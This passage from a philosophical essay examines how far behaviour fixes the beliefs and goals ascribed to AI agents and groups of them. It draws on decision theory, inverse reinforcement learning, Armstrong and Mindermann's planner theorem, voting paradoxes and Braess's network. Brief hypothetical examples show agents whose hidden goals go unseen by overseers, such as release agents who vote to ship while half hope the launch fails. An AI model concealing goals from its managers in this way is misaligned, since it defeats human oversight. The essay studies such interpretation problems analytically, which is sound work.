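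The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the two axioms that matter most here. State Neutrality requires that if one outcome is better than another, it is better in every state the agent thinks possible. The other requires that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on.

The server agent can satisfy these axioms on either profile. It prefers more money to less whether or not there is an outage, so its preferences meet State Neutrality. If we apply Savage's method to its choices, we get a probability of 0.5 for an outage, as in Profile B. But this result depends on treating a thousand dollars as equally valuable in both states. State Neutrality doesn't guarantee that, because it only requires the order of outcomes to be the same in each state, and multiplying all the values in one state by nine doesn't change their order.

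*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that Savage's probabilities are unique only under an implicit assumption that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this assumption, and it is "devoid of behavioral content" because no choice could confirm or refute it. Without it, infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. If Profile A is true of the server agent, a manager who relies on Savage's theorem will wrongly conclude that the agent overestimates outages.

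A defender of Savage can describe the outcomes more fully. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcome should be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade". Similarly, a thousand dollars during an outage and a thousand dollars in a normal week would be two different outcomes, and the defender could explicitly assign them different values.

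Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. One such assignment would deliver "a thousand dollars during an outage" in a week without an outage, which no act can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits Gaifman and Liu with a version that needs only two distinct acts with a constant outcome, which avoids many of these impossible assignments. But it still requires assuming that each of the two outcomes is worth the same in every state, and that assumption is what the dispute over the server agent is about.

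### What Bolker's theorem leaves open

So far the agent's acts have had no influence on the chance of an outage. Savage's theory needs this kind of independence too, and it's often unrealistic. An agent might buy equipment that prevents outages, for instance. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a theory without the restriction. He gave both a probability and a desirability to propositions, and he treated "I buy the backup server" as one more proposition. If a proposition *X* can come true in several mutually exclusive ways *X₁*, *X₂* and so on, its desirability is their average, weighted by how probable each would be if *X* were true:

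$$Des(X)=\sum_{i}Des(X_i)\,P(X_i\mid X)$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences which meet certain conditions fit this formula, but his theorem doesn't give a unique probability function. According to the encyclopedia, two probability functions can fit the same preferences and differ even on which of two propositions is more probable.

To see how, suppose an agent expects a launch to succeed, slip or fail. On a gloomy profile, it thinks failure more probable than success. On a hopeful profile, it thinks success more than three times as probable as failure, but it dreads failure much more:

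| Proposition | Gloomy: probability | Gloomy: desirability | Hopeful: probability | Hopeful: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launch succeeds | 0.30 | 4 | 0.54 | 2.22 |
| It succeeds or slips | 0.60 | 2 | 0.84 | 1.43 |
| It slips | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| It slips or fails | 0.70 | −1.71 | 0.46 | −2.61 |
| It fails | 0.40 | −3 | 0.16 | −7.5 |

Both profiles rank the five propositions in the same order. We get the hopeful profile from the gloomy one by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.2*D* and dividing its desirability by the same factor, where *D* is the proposition's desirability in the gloomy profile. The new probabilities still add up to 1 because the average desirability over the three possibilities is zero. The new desirability, *D*/(1 + 0.2*D*), increases with *D*, so the order stays the same.

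The construction works only if the factor is always positive. If there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for the agent, the factor would turn negative somewhere, and a probability can't be negative. Preferences with no upper or lower bound therefore do give a unique answer in Jeffrey's theory, but few people would want to assume that an AI agent has such preferences just to make its beliefs easier to find.

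The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave probabilities open, since reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be expected to fix a person's beliefs. Anyone who wants a unique answer can add conditions on which propositions the person finds more probable. Richard Bradley gets a unique answer by including the person's attitudes to "if" sentences. Joyce's remedy only helps an observer who has evidence of belief besides choices, such as trustworthy testimony, because choices alone don't show whether the extra conditions hold of the person's real beliefs. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) therefore treats the lack of uniqueness as a formal statement of how behaviour underdetermines belief and desire.

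### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Computer scientists face a related problem when they try to learn what an agent wants by watching it. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. That behaviour is represented as a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every state.

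Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because it makes every policy equally good and therefore optimal. Such solutions are silly, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* says, but they fit the data perfectly.

To rule out trivial solutions such as the zero reward, which gives no policy an advantage, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. But if an agent is nearly indifferent between two actions, this method can attribute to it a stronger preference than it has. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar criticism from 2010, that such methods treat the observed behaviour as clearly better than every alternative.

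Other rivals are less silly. Suppose an agent takes a program from draft to tested to shipped. It receives 10 points for shipping and nothing for testing, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a discount factor *γ* of 0.9. Now give each state *s* a number *Φ(s)*, known as its potential, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

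If "tested" has a potential of 4 and the other states have 0, then passing the tests earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and shipping earns 10 − 4 = 6. From the draft stage, the total is 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9, the same as the 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward. The agent can't gain by moving back and forth between "draft" and "tested", because each return to "draft" loses 4 points, which discounting reduces to 3.6, cancelling the reward for passing the tests. Ng and colleagues introduced this form of reward shaping in 1999. One observer can say that the agent likes passing tests and another that it cares only about shipping, because both rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour.

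In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked exactly how much each kind of data leaves open about a reward function. A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would leave several candidates. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the candidates that produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. This condition defines mathematically the distinction between harmless and harmful rivalry.

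In one of their cases, an action can lead to several next states. Suppose a deployment produces a clean log half the time and a faulty log the other half. Rewards of 6 for the clean log and 4 for the faulty one average 5, and so do rewards of 10 and 0. The agent will choose the same actions either way, even though the clean log matters far more under the second pair. The rewards for impossible transitions can be anything. If nothing the agent does can delete the log, its behaviour is compatible with a reward of either zero or a thousand for deleting it. This difference doesn't affect predictions about the agent in its present job, but it matters to someone who is about to give it permission to delete the log.

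Skalse and colleagues also proved that if a quantity computed from the reward is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is everything computed from that quantity. Better analysis of the same logs therefore can't recover information that the behaviour didn't contain.

### Partial identifiability in work since 2025

Recent research mostly assumes an agent that prefers better actions but doesn't always take them. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is the action's long-run value and *β* measures how consistently the agent picks the best action. If an agent ships a program 80% of the time and waits 20% of the time, *β* times the difference in value between shipping and waiting is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

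With *β* = 1, shipping is worth 1.39 more than waiting, but the values could be 1.39 and 0 or 101.39 and 100. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between the values of actions, so adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the policy unchanged. A researcher can add a normalization constraint to select one of the reward functions that fit. Like agreeing to measure height from sea level, this makes results comparable, but it doesn't reveal which reward function the agent has.

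*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula for all the rewards at time *t* that produce a given policy *π* over a fixed number of steps, with *β* set to 1:

$$r_t(s,a)=\log \pi_t(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]+\nu_t(s)$$

The function *ν* gives the value the agent expects from each state onward, and it can be any function that is zero at the end. An interpreter can therefore decide how good each state is for the agent and then calculate rewards that fit the policy. The paper proposes sparsity and rank as priors for choosing among the candidate rewards. Sparsity favours rewards that are zero in most places, which may be sensible for an agent with one narrow task but misleading for an agent that cares a little about many things.

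The ambiguity comes from the model, not from a weakness in any particular method. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses this point, and that expert behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a potential for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, where the rewards that fit can differ by shaping and in situations that the agent has zero probability of reaching. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already shown that perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward, though observing an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. For interacting agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only for a reward that approximately preserves their strategic behaviour.

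These results are fairly reassuring because they confine the rivals to a well-understood family, but they all assume that we know how the agent turns its goals into actions. Changing that assumption changes what we infer about the agent that ships 80% of the time. If *β* = 2, the agent is careful and mildly prefers shipping, which is worth 0.69 more to it than waiting. If *β* = 0.1, the agent is careless and strongly prefers shipping, which is worth 13.9 more. If *β* = −1, shipping is worth 1.39 less than waiting, and the agent usually ships because it tends to do the opposite of what it prefers.

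### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is. They described the agent as a reward function *R* paired with a planner *p*, the rational or faulty procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The pair fits a policy *π* when *p(R)* = *π*. They assumed the observer knows the policy and the environment completely, so watching longer wouldn't help.

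Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy *π*. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that produces *π* whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Three particular pairs show what this means. Suppose an agent chooses every day between rerunning its tests and shipping, and always reruns the tests.

| Pair | Reward for rerunning | Reward for shipping | How the planner works | Resulting action |
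|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Rerun |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Rerun |
| Fixed | 0 | 0 | Reruns the tests whatever the rewards | Rerun |

The table generalizes to any policy. For the rational pair, let *R* give 1 to whatever action the policy takes in a state and 0 to every other action. A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward then reproduces the policy. For the anti-rational pair, define the opposite planner −*p* as one that treats any reward the way *p* would treat its negative. Two minus signs cancel:

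$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi$$

The planner in the fixed pair produces *π* by definition, so no calculation is needed. The cancellation also holds if the rational planner is replaced by a complex or imperfect one. For example, a detailed profile of a person, including her biases, has an opposite that produces the same behavior by reversing both her goals and the way she pursues them.

An interpretivist may object that the anti-rational pair isn't a real rival. If an agent reliably reruns the tests, saying that it hates rerunning them and always does what it hates looks like a perverse way of saying that it wants to rerun them. The objection is persuasive when the planner is anti-rational in everything, but less so when it is rational in some things and makes mistakes in others. A person who keeps missing deadlines may not care about them or may be bad at planning, and a colleague who wants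 to help her needs to know which. Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind this use of goal ascriptions. They drew on a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the worst possible shortfall. If observed behaviour rules out no reward function, the helper can't rule out that one.

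### Why simplicity doesn't select the intended pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one, and the anti-rational and fixed pairs may seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy, since it only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
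2. Short programs can also turn the policy into the fixed pair or into the rational and anti-rational pairs in the table. So these pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy, and they are close to the simplest that fit.
3. Inserting two minus signs turns the intended pair, the one a sensible person would ascribe, into its opposite. So the two have about the same complexity.

Suppose the shortest program for a woman's policy has 10,000 bits, and a statement of her real goals and biases takes 12,000. A profile on which she wants nothing needs only the policy plus perhaps 50 bits for the instruction "do this whatever the reward", or 10,050 in total. The opposite of her real profile might take 12,020. Simplicity then favours the profile without goals, and barely distinguishes her real profile from its opposite.

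If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, a 20-bit difference makes the longer profile about a million times less likely than the shorter one. The intended profile may not be the shorter one, though, because a program that looks for the smallest loss can be as short as one that looks for the largest gain, so either profile may contain the extra minus signs. Even a million-to-one advantage over the opposite profile would not help the intended profile against the fixed pair, which is almost 2,000 bits shorter.

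Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, but didn't prove, that for humans the intended pair is more complicated than the policy. Their evidence includes the anchoring effect, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full profile has to include such details. They also noted that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple procedure for determining someone's goals.

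The conjecture is less convincing for some machines. The shortest description of how a chess program plays may well be its search procedure plus the scores that steer it, which are already a planner and a reward. In that case, no pair is simpler than the intended one. But the fixed pair and the opposite pair are still almost as simple, because steps 2 and 3 don't depend on the conjecture.

Like Millhouse's measure of simplicity, this one depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language that gives the intended pair the code "0" and all its rivals extremely long codes. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

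### Charity as an assumption about the planner

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hold that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

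Charity is an assumption of this kind. It requires the agent to be coherent, which limits the possible planners. An agent that always does what it likes least, or acts the same whatever it wants, has no good reason for anything it does, so a charitable interpreter rejects the anti-rational and fixed pairs. Lewis also presumes that Karl wants roughly what he ought to want, which limits the possible reward functions.

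Davidson would have disagreed with Armstrong and Mindermann about the status of the assumption. He held that charity is a condition of having beliefs and desires at all, so a creature whose behavior fit only an anti-rational profile would have neither. Armstrong and Mindermann write of a true decomposition of the policy, which an observer can get wrong with serious consequences. A functionalist can make sense of that if the planner and the reward are separate parts of a machine. For example, an engineer could mistakenly install a search procedure with its sign reversed.

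An interpreter also has to assume the right degree of rationality. If she assumes the agent is perfectly rational, she will treat every failure as something it wanted. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices risk doing this, and Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that anyone desired the failure. Allowing for random mistakes isn't enough, since people make the same mistakes repeatedly. Evans and colleagues instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. In the release team's case, an engineer who assumes the agents are rational and well informed will conclude from three weeks of delay that they want a delay. If she allows that they may keep overreacting to an old warning, the false-alarm profile fits their behavior again.

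But assumptions about rationality can't help an interpreter choose between Profiles A and B, because the server agent maximizes expected utility on both. She has to rely on charity's other demands, and they conflict. The presumption that the agent is largely right about the world favours A, on which it knows that outages are rare. The presumption that it has ordinary values favours B. Lewis's warning about training weakens the presumption about values for an AI agent, which makes A the better choice if the agent has seen the outage records. If it has seen only one bad month of logs, a high estimate of how often outages happen is reasonable, and B becomes more plausible. An interpreter who assumes the agent is well informed will therefore tend to explain its odd choices by odd goals, so she should check what information it had before assuming this.

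## Why groups allow more rival profiles

Checking what information a single agent had is straightforward in principle, but with a group, the interpreter first has to decide whose information counts. One member may know that outages are rare, while another has seen only a month when they were frequent. Members' goals may differ too, and what the group does depends on how their opinions and choices combine. An observer who sees only the result can therefore explain it in ways that don't arise for a single agent, as examples from voting, duelling and traffic show.

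### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose the payments company has three agents review each change to its software. They vote on whether the change is safe, whether a customer requested it, and whether to deploy it. All three accept the rule that the company should deploy a change exactly when it is both safe and requested. On one change, they vote as follows:

| | Safe | Requested | Deploy |
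|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

The company doesn't deploy the change, and an observer reads the tallies. She might conclude that the group believes the change is safe and requested but wants to stall. Or she might conclude that the group wants to deploy all and only the right changes, but doesn't believe this one is both safe and requested. If a single agent affirmed both premises and then refused to deploy, the observer would have reason to suspect a hidden goal or a lapse in reasoning. Here, the pattern comes from counting votes, so it can arise without any reviewer having a hidden goal or reasoning badly.

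The pattern isn't rare. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to vote yes or no on each premise, and all the votes are independent. There are 64 possible combinations of votes on the premises. Majorities accept both premises in 16 of them, and in 6 of those 16 a majority still opposes deployment. Copies of one model will probably agree more often than this, which would make the pattern less common.

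The group can avoid contradicting itself by voting on fewer questions. Under a premise-based procedure, the reviewers vote only on safety and on the request, and the rule determines whether to deploy. The company then deploys the change, although two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on deployment. With the same opinions, the company then holds the change back, and the group takes no official position on either premise.

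Knowing the procedure helps the observer. If only the deployment vote counts, the tallies on the premises are just a survey of the members, and a functionalist would deny that they are beliefs of the group. But suppose the company also uses those tallies elsewhere, so that a majority for "safe" cancels the remaining security scans and a majority for "requested" sends the customer an invoice. The group then acts as if the change were safe and requested when it handles scans and invoices, but not when it decides on deployment. The stalling profile explains all three acts with one set of beliefs but includes an unwelcome goal. The other profile keeps the welcome goal but implies that the group relies on a belief in one department and lacks it in another. An interpreter could also decline to choose, because List and Pettit expect a group agent to keep its picture of the world fairly consistent,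 and this group doesn't.

A premise-based procedure restores consistency but can commit the group to a decision that its members oppose. If there is a third condition, that the company can undo the change later, and each reviewer rejects a different condition, then each condition passes by two votes to one. The company therefore deploys a change that all three reviewers oppose. The group then resembles the politicians who vote under pressure for a ban that none of them supports, except that here the procedure causes the mismatch.

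### Agreement for opposed reasons

Unanimous decisions seem easier to interpret, since nobody has to count votes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show why they may not be. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling off the duel at 0. Suppose each gives himself a 0.9 chance of winning. Each then expects:

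$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-5)=0.4$$

This is better than 0, so both turn up. Each man would have backed out if he had put his chance of winning below 5/6. Their beliefs contradict each other, since they can't both have a 0.9 chance of winning. The sum of their values is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins.

Two coding agents could be in the same position. Suppose Elm and Oak have each written a version of a module, and they agree to a contest in which the company adopts the winner's version and deletes the loser's. They have the same values and confidence as the gentlemen. An observer is trying to work out what the pair believes and wants.

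On one profile, the pair expects Elm to win and would welcome that, while on another it expects and would welcome a win for Oak. Both profiles predict the contest. A more balanced profile, on which the pair wants the highest total value for its two members, doesn't predict it, whatever the observer adds about the pair's beliefs. If the total is −4 whoever wins, no opinion about the winner makes the contest attractive.

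She could give one agent's values more weight. But even if the pair were certain that Elm would win, Elm's values would have to count more than five times as much as Oak's for the contest to seem worthwhile. With that weighting, the pair's goals would effectively be Elm's.

The total also depends on a choice that neither agent's behaviour settles. Multiplying all of Elm's values by 10 changes none of Elm's decisions, as Davidson's point about rescaling desires implies, but it changes the total after a victory for Elm from −4 to 10 − 5 = 5. To add the values up, an interpreter has to know how much a unit on Elm's scale is worth on Oak's. This question doesn't arise for a single agent. Some verdicts are the same under any rescaling. If both agents thought the contest was an even match, each would expect −2, and the contest would be a bad idea however we weighted their values.

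Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, gives a general recipe for such cases. Take an event *E* and two outcomes, *c* and *c′*. One option brings *c* if *E* happens and *c′* if it doesn't, and the other option does the reverse. We can write the difference between their expected utilities for an agent as a product:

$$\big[P(E)-P(\text{not }E)\big]\times\big[U(c)-U(c')\big]$$

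Suppose one agent thinks *E* is likely and prefers *c*. Both factors are positive, so their product is positive and the agent prefers the first option. Another agent thinks *E* is unlikely and prefers *c′*. Both factors are negative, so their product is still positive. The two agents choose the same option, although they disagree about how likely *E* is and which outcome is better.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and gives the example of a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away the country's old way of life, others because they expect it to add only a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin proves that if two people satisfy Savage's axioms, assign different probabilities and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for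 opposed reasons.

Mongin, like Gilboa and colleagues, studied how a society should combine its members' preferences, but their results also constrain an interpreter. Many economists accept the Pareto principle, under which a society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. An interpreter might adopt a similar rule and also require the group to satisfy Savage's axioms, with its own probabilities and values. Mongin reports a theorem that, under some technical conditions, only dictatorial solutions meet these requirements, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stricter version of the Pareto principle, there is no solution. Elm and Oak illustrate the difficulty, since the simplest profiles that explain their contest copy one agent or the other.

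Gilboa and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting the principle to cases where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's probabilities and values are then weighted combinations of its members'. With equal weights, the pair gives Elm an even chance and prefers no contest. That seems a sensible view of what would be good for the pair, but it doesn't explain what the pair does. An interpreter who adopted it would have to add that the pair regularly fails to act on its own preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also traces earlier impossibility results to spurious unanimity, but finds a related conflict even among individuals who share the same set of candidate probabilities.

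Spurious unanimity can easily mislead managers. Suppose all six release agents vote to ship. Three expect the launch to succeed and want it to. The other three expect it to crash and want the company to abandon the program. The minutes record unanimous support for the launch, so nobody reading them could tell that half the team hopes it fails.

### Traffic that looks like teamwork

Elm and Oak made an agreement, but agents can also produce an orderly pattern without one. Suppose many drivers choose between two roads into a city. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of them use it, and the wide road always takes one hour. For AI agents, the narrow road might be a shared server that slows down as more of them use it, and the wide road a machine that always takes an hour.

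All the drivers take the narrow road, so each spends an hour travelling. They could do better as a group, because the average time is:

$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1=x^2+1-x$$

This is lowest when half of them take each road. The narrow road then takes half an hour, the wide road an hour, and the average is 0.75 hours. At least three profiles explain why they don't split up:

- **The selfish profile:** the drivers have no shared goal. Each wants a short trip, and the narrow road is never slower than the wide one.
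- **The false-belief profile:** the drivers want the lowest average time, but they believe as a group that the narrow road takes only *x*/2 hours.
- **The odd-goal profile:** the drivers know the real times, and their shared goal is to make *x*²/2 + 1 − *x* as small as possible.

Under the false-belief profile, the group calculates the average using the imagined time on the narrow road instead of the real one. The average becomes *x* · *x*/2 + (1 − *x*), or *x*²/2 + 1 − *x*. It falls until *x* reaches 1, so the group sends everyone down the narrow road and expects an average of half an hour. The odd-goal group wants to minimize this same average, so the two profiles rank every possible split in the same order. As with the server agent, one profile ascribes a false belief and the other a strange goal.

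The selfish profile has no counterpart for a single agent. It fits because *x*²/2 + 1 − *x* is a potential function, which means that its changes reflect what each individual gains by switching. (Potentials in reward shaping are a different concept.) When a few drivers move from the wide road to the narrow one, the function falls by the fraction who moved times 1 − *x*, the time each of them saves. Selfish moves therefore always lower the function. It reaches its minimum when nobody can save time by switching, and the crowd then looks like one agent that has achieved a goal.

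The same thing happens in any road network where each road's time depends on its own traffic. The potential function adds up, for every road *r*, the travel times as the road fills from empty to its actual traffic *T_r*:

$$\Phi=\sum_{r}\int_{0}^{T_r} t_r(u)\,du$$

This formula also suggests how a group could form the false belief. If its records cover a morning on which traffic on the narrow road rose steadily from zero to *x*, the average time in those records is *x*/2. A planner that mistook this average for the time at full traffic would make exactly the required error.

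Some interactions have no potential function. Suppose two agents each choose one of two ports, and the first wants to match the second while the second wants to differ from the first. Whatever they have chosen, one of them gains by switching, and after four such switches they are back where they started. A potential function would have to fall with every switch and still return to its original value, which is impossible. An observer therefore can't describe the switches as steady progress towards a shared goal.

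### Braess's network as a test

The two-road example is evidence against the interpretation that the drivers want the lowest average time and know the real times, because such drivers would have split between the two roads. On other roads, they are harder to distinguish from selfish drivers. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network that is useful for comparing the two kinds of driver.

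Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. One route starts on a narrow road, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, and ends on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The other starts on a wide road and ends on a narrow one. If 2,000 drivers take each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Selfish drivers will settle on this split, which also gives the lowest possible average time, so informed cooperation explains the split equally well.

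The authorities then open a free link that takes no time and joins the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. At first, a driver who uses both narrow roads needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes, and everyone's trip has grown to 80 minutes. No driver gains by returning alone to an old route, because 40 minutes on a narrow road plus 45 on a wide one is 85.

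An informed group that wanted the lowest average time would never let this happen, because it could ignore the link and keep its 65 minutes. It could even lower the average slightly, to about 64.7 minutes, by sending 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each old route. The rise to 80 minutes therefore rules out the informed-cooperation profile.

It doesn't refute the false-belief profile. A group that believes a narrow road takes *T*/200 minutes expects trips to take 10 + 45 = 55 minutes without the link and 20 + 20 = 40 minutes if everyone uses the link, so it sends everyone that way.

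| Profile | Average without the link | Average with the link | Fits the rise to 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 65 | 80 | Yes |
| Informed cooperation | 65 | 64.7 | No |
| False belief | 65 | 80 | Yes |
| Odd goal | 65 | 80 | Yes |

The false-belief profile survives for a general reason. Suppose a road takes *aT* + *b* minutes, and the group halves the part that depends on traffic. It then thinks the road's *T* drivers spend a total of:

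$$T\left(\frac{aT}{2}+b\right)=\frac{aT^2}{2}+bT=\int_0^T(au+b)\,du$$

The result is that road's share of the potential function. A group with this false belief will therefore minimize the potential function in every network of such roads, and so will a crowd of selfish drivers. An observer can never tell them apart by opening and closing more roads of this kind, as long as the group makes the same mistake about each new road.

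Telling the drivers the real times might help distinguish the profiles. A cooperative group that had been mistaken would move to the better split, but selfish drivers who already knew the times would have no reason to change. Ordinary experience should have a similar effect. A group that expects 40 minutes and spends 80 has plain evidence of its mistake on the first morning, so the principle of charity counts more heavily against the false-belief profile each day. That profile remains reasonable if whatever plans the routes never receives the actual times. Each driver might know how long the trip took while a shared planner still uses the old figures, so members can have knowledge that the group doesn't use.

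Lewis's preference for natural contents counts against the odd goal, which is less natural than a short trip or a low average time. The selfish profile needs neither an odd goal nor a persistent error, so I think it is the best explanation of real traffic. Its advantage is smaller for agents that share instructions and a planner, because the interpreter then has independent grounds to expect a common goal.

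### What one pattern of play reveals about rewards

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to infer goals from the behaviour of interacting agents. Inverse game theory infers the players' payoffs from how they play, and multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning does the same for agents that act over many steps. Both usually assume that the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

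Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how little one equilibrium reveals. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. An observer sees both hunt the stag. If this is an equilibrium, neither hunter would do better by leaving for a hare while the other stays with the stag. Nothing follows about the rewards when both hunt hares, or about the reward to a hunter whose partner has left. The last two columns give two of their reward tables that fit the observation, next to an ordinary stag hunt. Each cell lists the rewards of the first and second hunter:

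| What they do | Ordinary stag hunt | Stag always best | Hares safe for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 10, 10 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first hunts the stag | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only the second hunts the stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hares | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The tables lead to different predictions if the second hunter goes after a hare. In the ordinary stag hunt, the first hunter should do the same, because 1 is better than 0. In the other two games, the first hunter should stay with the stag. The last game has two more equilibria, in which one hunter chases a hare and the other hunts the stag.

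A single agent's behaviour also fits many reward functions, but Freihaut and Ramponi point out an additional ambiguity in games. All of a single agent's optimal policies are equally good for it, whereas a game's equilibria can differ in value. In the ordinary stag hunt, both hunters chasing hares is also an equilibrium. Each gets 1 and would rather have the 10 from hunting the stag together, but neither switches because a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. An observer who treated the pair as one agent would conclude that it prefers hares to stags. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, describes five friends who would each like to go to a bar together but stay at home because they don't know that the others want to go. It would be wrong to conclude from their behaviour that they wanted to stay at home.

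Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is entropy regularization, which gives each agent a small reward for varying its choices. This makes the equilibrium unique. Each agent also tries every action occasionally, and the frequencies reveal how much it values the actions it seldom takes. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) works out the conditions under which an observer can identify payoffs from such behaviour in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But an observer of an AI collective usually wants to find out whether its members share a goal, and treating their interaction as zero-sum assumes that they don't.

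The methods must also make an assumption about how consistently the agents choose better actions. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses the harder problem of inferring rewards and the degree of rationality together. The ambiguity between the careful and the careless shipping agent then arises for every player.

### Inferring who cooperates with whom

An observer can also take the agents' rewards as known and infer which agents are working together. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that does this for a stag hunt with three hunters on a grid. A hare is worth 1 point to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, split among the hunters who catch it, but at least two hunters must reach its square at the same moment to catch it.

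The program considers several ways the hunters might be planning. A hunter may treat the others as part of the environment and choose the best response to what it expects them to do. Or some of the hunters may plan jointly, as if a single team controlled them to maximize its members' total reward. The program can also combine these methods, with two hunters planning jointly and the third responding to them. It then calculates how probable the observed moves would be under each arrangement and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each arrangement.

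Suppose a hunter would approach the stag with probability 0.8 if it were cooperating and 0.3 if it were hunting alone. If the observer starts with even odds, one step towards the stag raises the probability of cooperation to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. A second step towards the stag raises it to about 0.88, but a step towards a hare instead can reverse the conclusion.

Shum and colleagues showed nine such scenes to 37 people and asked them, at three points in each scene, which hunters were cooperating. The program's answers closely matched theirs, often after a single move and before anyone had caught anything. Both sets of answers also changed in the same places, for example when a hunter who seemed to be cornering a stag turned aside for a hare. In one scene, people recognized a team sooner than the program did. Shum and colleagues suggest that people expect more cooperation than the program's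 starting assumption, which made all arrangements equally likely.

The experiment shows that an observer can distinguish teams from individuals with very little data, provided she knows the rewards and the agents know the situation. It doesn't address the rival profiles in the traffic example. Applied to Braess's network, the same method could favour selfish planning over informed teamwork, but it couldn't identify a team with a false belief about the roads, because that isn't one of the hypotheses it compares. The match with human judgments shows that the program's reasoning resembles people's, but not that its conclusions about the hunters are correct.

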